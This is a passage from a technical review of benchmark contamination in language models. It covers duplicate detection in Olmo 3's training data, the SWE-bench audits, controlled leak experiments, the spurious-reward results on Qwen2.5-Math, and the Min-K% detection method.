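A shorter window would catch more rewordings but also delete unrelated text that happens to contain a stock phrase. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the filters that developers disclosed for nine models or model families. The window sizes ranged from 10 to 20, and GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a filter based on meaning, and it didn't explain how the filter worked.

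Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* how reworded test questions leaked into the training data of their model, Soofi S. They had built a training dataset by paraphrasing the training sections of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has no training section, but Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, labels its only section "train" by default. The script selected data by label, so the dataset included paraphrased GPQA questions in both English and German.

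The team had monitored the model's benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing strange. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Over the same period, the model gained 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval, so the 11-point gain on GPQA-Diamond did not stand out. It isn't clear how much of that gain came from the leak.

Outsiders found the problem soon after release by reading the published dataset, which they could not have done with a closed model. The team withdrew its GPQA scores and now checks every dataset against a list of genuine training sections. It also added a string filter, but this would probably have missed many of the paraphrases.

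### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many semantic duplicates get into a real training set. They chose Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total.

First, an embedding model converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The researchers compared each test problem with each training text by cosine similarity,

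cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. For each test problem, they took up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, all from the most similar 0.1%. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged whether each candidate was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro checked the ones it had flagged. This second stage was necessary because similarity isn't a reliable test by itself. Even at similarities above 0.8, only 60% to 85% of the pairs were duplicates.

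The researchers did this for two programming benchmarks. CodeForces consists of competition problems, and MBPP consists of short exercises for beginners. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem.

The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly flagged at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the test problem was only a special case of the training problem. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

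Spiesberger and colleagues call their results lower bounds because the search missed some duplicates. But false alarms inflate the results, especially since a single match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would produce at least one false match for 78% of problems. The check by Gemini 3 Pro should have removed most of these false matches, but the error rates above are for the first judge only. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

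The results also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. A training item counts as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even when the two look different. Only about 25% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs were close copies or plain rewordings in the same language. Another 63% were different problems that the same algorithm solves.

Some of these pairs are clearly leaks. One CodeForces problem is about Alice and Bob taking turns to eat cakes, and the training data contains a reworded version with the same names, rules and limits. Others look more like ordinary study material. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. The judge matched it to the standard exercise of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The same algorithm works for both if you replace each 0 with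 1 and each 1 with −1, but noticing this is much of the difficulty. Keeping MBPP private would not have kept that exercise out of the training data, so this match is closer to distributional than to direct contamination in the taxonomy of Angulo and colleagues.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported the model's score on this benchmark and has since fixed the error. The score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage, so the copies probably added no more than about 4.5 percentage points.

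Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the confirmed duplicates from CodeForces and MBPP.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 shared characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3 (13 shared words) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | less than 0.1% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These rates probably understate how well the filters work on raw data. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so many of the easiest matches would have been removed before the search began. The broad definition also lowers the rates, because a string filter can't be expected to match two different problems solved by the same algorithm. The table does show that developers who run a normal filter can still have many duplicates left.

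### Training on duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues next tested whether duplicates raise scores. They used ZebraLogic, MBPP and 250 murder mysteries from MuSR with two suspects each. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning traces for the training examples.

They were looking for shallow generalization, a gain that extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore had a control from a similar field: detective stories (TrueDetective) for MuSR, science questions (ARC-Challenge) for ZebraLogic and programming problems (HumanEval) for MBPP. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MuSR results are for the most heavily altered duplicates, and the ZebraLogic results are for the paraphrased ones.

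| Benchmark and training data | Before | Half with duplicates | Unseen half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
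| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, so the model wasn't just memorizing answers and seems to have learned how to solve this type of mystery. In a shorter run, reasoning traces from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini raised accuracy to about 82%, compared with 86% to 87% for traces from Claude Opus 4.5. Training on texts that were similar to MuSR problems but not duplicates had almost no effect.

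The evidence that these gains are shallow is much weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. The test is so hard for the model that it could get better at solving mysteries without its score changing. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so it is weak evidence about logic puzzles, and the ZebraLogic result is doubtful anyway because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles. On HumanEval, the most suitable control, semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy by 11.7 points, which looks like a real improvement in programming because the gain was larger than on MBPP's own unseen half.

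In another experiment, the researchers tried to use a realistic amount of contamination. About 40% of the candidates sampled from the top 0.1% for MBPP were duplicates, or 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples for each test item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate and compared the result with fine-tuning on clean data. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was as follows:

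| Model | Before | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the result for Olmo is fragile. After five passes, the contaminated version was no better than the clean one, and part of the later gap appeared because the clean version got worse. All three models also started close to the 50% that guessing would give. The duplicates may have taught them how to approach a task they could barely do, and a model that already does the task well might gain less.

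The rate is also realistic only in a limited sense, because it comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are widespread, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because the experiment duplicated 125 test items at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows that a modest number of duplicates can raise scores on items that never leaked, but not that duplicates add 10 points to a typical model's published score.

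### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified a standard test of programming ability, then abandoned it in February 2026. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. The bug reports and their fixes are public, so they can easily get into training data.

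OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination and faulty tasks as the reasons. To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its identification number. These results prove that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but they don't show how many points this added to each model's score.

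For the other part of the audit, experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

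Underspecified tasks and contamination make each other worse. Skill alone doesn't help a model guess an arbitrary function name, but remembering the original fix does. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning trace mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

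The faulty tasks also make high scores harder to interpret. There are about 82 of them, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and further gains near that level could easily come from memory or lucky guesses. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

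OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Later in 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks. A separate review by five engineers per task counted 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

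This time the reason was poor task quality. As with SWE-bench Verified, some tests required details that the description left out. Other tests accepted incomplete fixes, which was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. About another 23% to 25% of all tasks had faults that could make a correct solution fail. A model that failed all of these and passed everything else would score 75% to 77%, a few points below the best score of 80.3%. The best model must therefore have passed some of the tasks that reviewers considered unfair. It could have done so by inferring the missing details from the surrounding code, guessing them or reproducing the original fix from memorized training data.

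## How much exposure to a test raises the score

OpenAI showed that leading models had been exposed to parts of SWE-bench Verified, but could not tell how many points this had added to their scores. The increase depends on how many items leaked and how much exposure raises a model's chance of solving each one.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Let *c* be the share of a test's items that leaked, *a* the model's accuracy on the clean items and *b* its accuracy on the leaked ones. The score is

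*S* = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cb*.

Suppose a fraction *c* = 20% of the items leaked, and the model solves *a* = 60% of the clean items and *b* = 95% of the leaked ones. It then scores 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%. If it would have solved 60% of the leaked items anyway, the leak added *c*(*b* − *a*) = 0.2 × (95 − 60) = 7 points.

Nobody can work back from the 67% to the size of the leak, because the equation has three unknowns. Very different situations give the same score:

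| Share of items leaked | Accuracy on leaked items | Accuracy on clean items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 95% | 63.9% | 67% |
| 20% | 95% | 60% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% | 39% | 67% |
| 20% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

In the last row, a fifth of the test leaked, but the leak didn't change the score. Searching the training data can give an estimate of *c*, but the effect of the leak also depends on *b* − *a*. About half of ZebraLogic leaked into Olmo 3's training data, and the model's score rose by 4.5 points during that stage of training. If the copies caused the whole rise, they raised accuracy on the leaked puzzles by about 9 points, far less than the 35 points in the example.

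Comparing a model's accuracy on leaked and clean items doesn't reliably show how much exposure raises the score either. The leaked items may be older, more popular or easier, so the model might have done better on them even without exposure. Exposure can also raise accuracy on items that never leaked, as in the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues looked for, and this makes *a* too high.

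Under the formula, a leak can add at most *c*(100 − *a*) points to the score. A 20% leak therefore adds at most 8 points for a model that solves 60% of the clean items, and at most 0.6 points for one that solves 97%. To find out how much a leak actually adds, researchers have to control the exposure themselves.

### Copies of MATH in the pretraining data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including the solutions. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so extra copies replaced web text and did not lengthen the training. One copy is about 1.4 million tokens, so a hundred copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data but only 2% of the largest model's.

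Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped almost to its maximum.

The models' loss responded to contamination much earlier than their scores did. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each next token of the reference solution. The researchers fitted a curve of loss against computing power and extrapolated it to unlimited computing power. Without contamination, the loss levelled off at 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 3% per token. With 316 copies of the test, it levelled off at 0.0347, or about 97% per token. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below the 3.594 limit. The extrapolation from such small models is uncertain, but the result shows that a test can clearly change a model's probabilities before it visibly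 affects the score.

Accuracy lags behind the probability per token because a model that cannot do the mathematics has to reproduce the whole solution from memory. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it has a 37% chance of reproducing 100 tokens correctly and a 2% chance of reproducing 400. At 99.9% per token, the chances are 90% and 67%. A small increase in the probability per token can therefore raise accuracy a lot.

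In most of the models, the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution followed *E* + *kt*^(−α), so the models became surer of the next token as they got further into the solution. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of reproducing all *n* tokens:

*P*(*n*) ≈ exp(−*E*(*n* − 1) − *k*(*n*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)).

When *E* is clearly above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length, so the model is very unlikely to recite a long solution. When *E* is close to zero and α is below 1, the probability falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is instead above 1, it levels off at exp(−*k*/(α − 1)), so the model has a fair chance of reciting a solution of any length.

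Sampling temperature matters for the same reason. Near temperature 0, a model almost always picks a token to which it assigns 99% probability. At higher temperatures, it sometimes picks a different token, and a model that relies on memory cannot recover. With 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of the clean models. With 10 copies or fewer, it only halved accuracy. On the largest model with 316 copies, the same change cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and eliminated almost all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

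The researchers also tested whether the models had learned any mathematics from the copies. They reworded the problems in one version of the test and changed the numbers in another. Every model they tested, with up to 316 copies, solved at most two of the 5,000 problems (0.04%) on either version. The models had memorized the text so literally that they failed even when only the wording changed.

This is weaker evidence about contamination in general. The clean models also scored about zero, so models of this size cannot do competition mathematics with or without a leak. A model that could already solve some of the problems might be able to apply a remembered method to new numbers.

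Training for up to 16 times as long on fresh web text lowered the loss of clean models on the MATH test but raised the loss of heavily contaminated models, because the fresh text diluted the copies of the test. The change from falling to rising loss came at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter model.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test and raised the loss of models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases, so the contaminated models were learning something general while they forgot the test. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a fall in a test score after fine-tuning, which developers normally read as damage, may mean that the effect of contamination is fading.

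### Leaking answers one at a time

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in larger models, using tasks that nobody can solve without the leaked information. In a typical task, a short Python program keeps only the records whose value is at or above a threshold, and the model has to choose whether that threshold is 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task comes with a unique key, and a private list gives the correct option for each key. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

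There are 2,048 families of tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. Before any model was tested, a program ran all four options on hidden data. It kept a family only if one option always gave the correct output and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of the data.

For each model and programming language, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. Singh trained one on the answers to half of the families and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Each family is its own control because only one of the two adapters was trained on its answer. This removes the problem that leaked items may be easier than clean ones. The full experiment used 589,824 responses.

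The table shows accuracy on the original tasks, in percent, and the gain from exposure on three versions of the tasks, in percentage points. The renamed version has different table and column names or different data fields.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain, original | Gain, paraphrased | Gain, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
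| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are statistically significant, and paraphrasing had almost no effect on them. Renaming roughly halved the gain in two cases and left it unchanged in the other two.

The gains are small given that the adapters were trained on each answer 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. If a model has memorized a share *p* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is 25 + 75*p* percent. Under that assumption, the gains correspond to memorizing between 4% and 14% of the answers.

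However, different settings might have given larger or smaller gains. Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of their full strength, and used a temperature of 1.8 for Gemma on SQL and 0.7 for the rest. Singh also used only one adapter for each half, so the confidence intervals leave out the variation between training runs. The experiment shows that exposure can raise scores after a paraphrase, but nobody could correct a published score by subtracting the 3 to 11 points gained here.

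### Why rewording destroyed one effect and not the other

The two experiments differ most in what leaked. In LeakScale, the model has to connect a key with a value, and the key stays the same in every version of the task, so a paraphrase changes only the text around it. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, the wording of the problem is the only cue, so rewording it removes what the model would need to recall the solution. The model also has to write a solution of up to 1,949 tokens, whereas in LeakScale it picks one of four options.

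Model size and the stage of training probably matter too. Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B can recognize that two differently worded instructions mean the same thing, while a model with 344 million parameters is much worse at this. The adapters also learned the answers at the end of training, with no later data to dilute them. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

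Both experiments used tasks that the models could not do without the leak, which makes the effect of memory easy to see. Frontier models, however, solve most items on ordinary benchmarks without help. We don't know how exposure affects their scores on the items they solve only some of the time, where a partly remembered hint may be enough. Neither experiment shows what exposure does when a model reasons at length before it answers. Singh had both models answer without a reasoning trace, and the models in the other experiment were too small to solve the problems by reasoning.

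Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies of the test, but lost the advantage sooner when they trained on fresh data. A frontier model trains on far more fresh data than any model in the experiment. In a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, the upper end for Alibaba's Qwen models, a hundred copies of the MATH test would make up about 0.0004% of the text.

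### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

Outside researchers cannot run such an experiment on a commercial model's pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best-studied case of suspected contamination in a real model.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained this model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse signals. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training and rose under every one of them:

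| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss is the strangest case. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. When the rewards are random, every answer's advantage is zero on average, so training should not favor any particular kind of answer. This is true even if the model's answers are often correct, because the penalized answers are then often correct too.

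Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse, but random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, rewards that did not use correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Finishing a problem from its first words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had memorized the older tests. They gave it only the beginning of each problem and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly. In one case, they gave Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family, the words "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". It supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and then the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question about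 divisors.

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed word for word after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath (272 problems) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

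This is strong evidence that MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024 problems were in Qwen2.5's training data. Llama's results show that the endings can rarely be predicted from the beginnings, and Qwen's results on the newest tests show that skill at mathematics isn't enough to guess them. The choice to show the models 60% of each problem matters, though. When they saw 80%, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, presumably because many problems end in stock phrases.

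Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's rate was 2%. But completion rates don't measure how many points the leak added, because a model can remember a problem that it could have solved anyway, in which case *b* − *a* is zero for that problem.

The 53.6% on incomplete problems is higher than the 49.4% that Shao and colleagues measured on complete ones before training, probably mainly because the prompts differed. Wu and colleagues left out the official chat template, the standard text that developers wrap around a user's message, and found that the template sharply lowered the scores of the Qwen base models. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back up to the score it had without the template.

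*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt, with no training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that anyone who credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning should at least show that it beats what the original model can do with a good prompt, such as one that includes worked examples, a standard by which random rewards achieved very little.

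### Fresh arithmetic problems

To test the contamination explanation, Wu and colleagues generated problems that could not have leaked into the model's training data. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the integers 0 to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of those integers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with 5 steps, and separately on 700 with 10 steps, and kept 300 of each length for testing.

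The answers are often long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid out. The researchers instead rewarded closeness. If the model answers *x* and the true value is *y*, the reward is

*r* = 1 − 0.5 min(|*x* − *y*|, 1) − 0.5 min(|*x* − *y*|/(|*y*| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One of the 5-step problems has the answer 8586.000365. An answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward, and an answer of 8500 still earns about 0.495, because it is only 1% off.

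With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems. When the researchers inverted the reward, performance quickly collapsed. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination, since a model that was simply good at mathematics should also have benefited from random rewards on clean problems.

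Wu and colleagues also explain how rewards decided by a coin toss could bring out memorized answers. GRPO clips its updates, which means that in one round of training it stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has grown or shrunk by more than 20%. A token at 50% can move between 40% and 60%, so clipping limits it in both directions. A token at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so clipping only limits how far it can fall, and its probability tends to drift upwards. Tokens in MATH-500 answers typically started with high probabilities, while tokens in 10-step arithmetic started at around 50%.

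### Other explanations for the random-reward effect

Shao and colleagues agree that training brought out something the model had already learned, but they think it was a habit of writing code rather than a set of answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to as much as 95.6%.

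The researchers also tested the model's habit of writing code by making it begin every solution with a sentence about using Python. This raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo 2 models. The first model also kept its accuracy on familiar benchmark questions when the numbers were changed, which is hard to explain if it was only recalling answers. However, it stopped writing code when the researchers rewrote the same problem as a different story, so the habit may come from training on problems very similar to those in the test.

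In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards strengthen such habits because of clipping, and that the gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". When they switched clipping off, the gains did not reliably appear.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The calculation is less convincing than the runs because it compares only the sizes of the two parts. The unclipped part is random and cancels out over many updates, while a small push in a constant direction adds up.

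Chen and colleagues' explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less, even though it may also be contaminated. The effect therefore isn't limited to Qwen, but these results don't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

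The theory behind the explanation also doesn't show why random rewards should raise a strong model's accuracy. Suppose that 14 of a group of 16 answers are correct. Accurate rewards would give the correct answers a total push of 14 × (1 − 14/16) = 1.75, before dividing by the standard deviation. According to the theory, random rewards destroy all of this on average (14 × 2/16 = 1.75). When half the answers are correct, the loss is 4, so a strong model loses less and its training is more stable.

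*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the contamination account with evidence from the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As the model trained on rewards for incorrect answers, it became more confident of the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but less confident about the text as a whole. In Llama, confidence in both fell. The researchers traced the effect to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal values from the trained model into the original one. They could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests by scaling certain neurons in those layers.

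But they used a doubtful rule to identify memorized questions, counting a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Neurons that switched on a better way of writing solutions would produce the same change. They chose MATH-500 and MinervaMath as their contaminated tests because spurious rewards changed those scores the most. Yet in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems. Either the completion test misses a lot of contamination or something else raised the MinervaMath score.

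Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that training with random rewards can raise accuracy even when leaked test items cannot explain the gain. They generated new grade-school arithmetic problems and trained versions of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in its development. For one version, saved at the start of the stage when its developers added more task-focused data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 percentage points, from 13.5%.

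The effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the average gain. Across twelve versions from the same stage of development, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. The task-focused data may also have made the model familiar with this type of problem, so the result rules out leaked items but not distributional contamination.

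Two of their other experiments help narrow down the cause. In the first, two versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so Chen and colleagues' explanation, the share of correct responses in the training material, can't be the whole explanation. In the second, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. A model can't learn to solve problems from meaningless text, so it must have become better at using a skill it already had, perhaps just by following the expected format more reliably.

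### What the arithmetic test can and cannot separate

The test with RandomCalculation would separate the explanations if they made different predictions about it. Mostly they don't:

| Explanation of the gain on MATH-500 | Expected effect of random rewards on new multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|
| The model recalls memorized answers | None |
| The model writes code more often | Probably small, because it still has to do the arithmetic itself |
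| The model adapts to the prompt and answer format | Small and early |
| Any model that is good at mathematics benefits | Large |
| A model benefits on problems that it already solves well | Small, because long calculations are hard for it |

The small, unstable gains count against the idea that any mathematically strong model will benefit, the only alternative Wu and colleagues set out to test, but they fit all the other explanations. The experiment also changed more than the novelty of the problems. Long calculations with awkward decimals need different skills from competition problems. The correct reward also gave partial credit, while the random reward was still 0 or 1 with equal probability.

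New competition problems are a fairer comparison. Yan and colleagues report that spurious rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on LiveMathBench only slightly, and that the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this gain to format. The contrast with MATH-500 suggests that memory contributed to the gain on MATH-500, although LiveMathBench may also be harder for the model.

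*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Still, Qwen2.5 had certainly seen much of MATH-500, and a better prompt accounts for much of the apparent gain from random rewards. Memory and prompting may also work together, since a prompt that suits the model can help it recall a solution. No experiment has yet measured how many of the 21.4 points came from memory. Wu and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both found signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3, a newer model.

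## Detecting contamination from a model's behaviour

Most developers keep their training data secret, so an outsider who suspects contamination can only study how the model behaves. One method is to give the model the start of a test problem and see whether it writes the rest, as Wu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5. Other methods look for less obvious signs in the probabilities the model gives to a text, or in its scores. Membership inference is the general problem of deciding whether a text was in the training data.

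Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three in ten such pairs in the wrong order.

### Min-K% probability

Training makes the training text more probable, so a high probability is a possible sign of exposure. But simple text is probable anyway. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at the least likely tokens. They assumed that unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that text from the training data rarely does. Their method, Min-K%, has four steps:

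1. Run the text through the model and record the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Select the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues used 20%.
3. Average the log-probabilities of the *E* selected tokens: Min-K%(*x*) = (1/*E*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).
4. Classify the text as a member if the average is above a threshold.

In a text of ten tokens, Min-K% uses the two least likely tokens. If their probabilities are 0.1% and 1%, the score is −5.8. If they are 5% and 10%, the score is −2.6, which is more typical of training data. However, the second text may score higher only because it consists of common words, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to misclassify such texts.

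Shi and colleagues tested the method on WikiMIA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia articles about events. The members were 394 old articles, and the non-members were 394 articles from 2023 or later, which the models could not have been trained on. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the average over all tokens.

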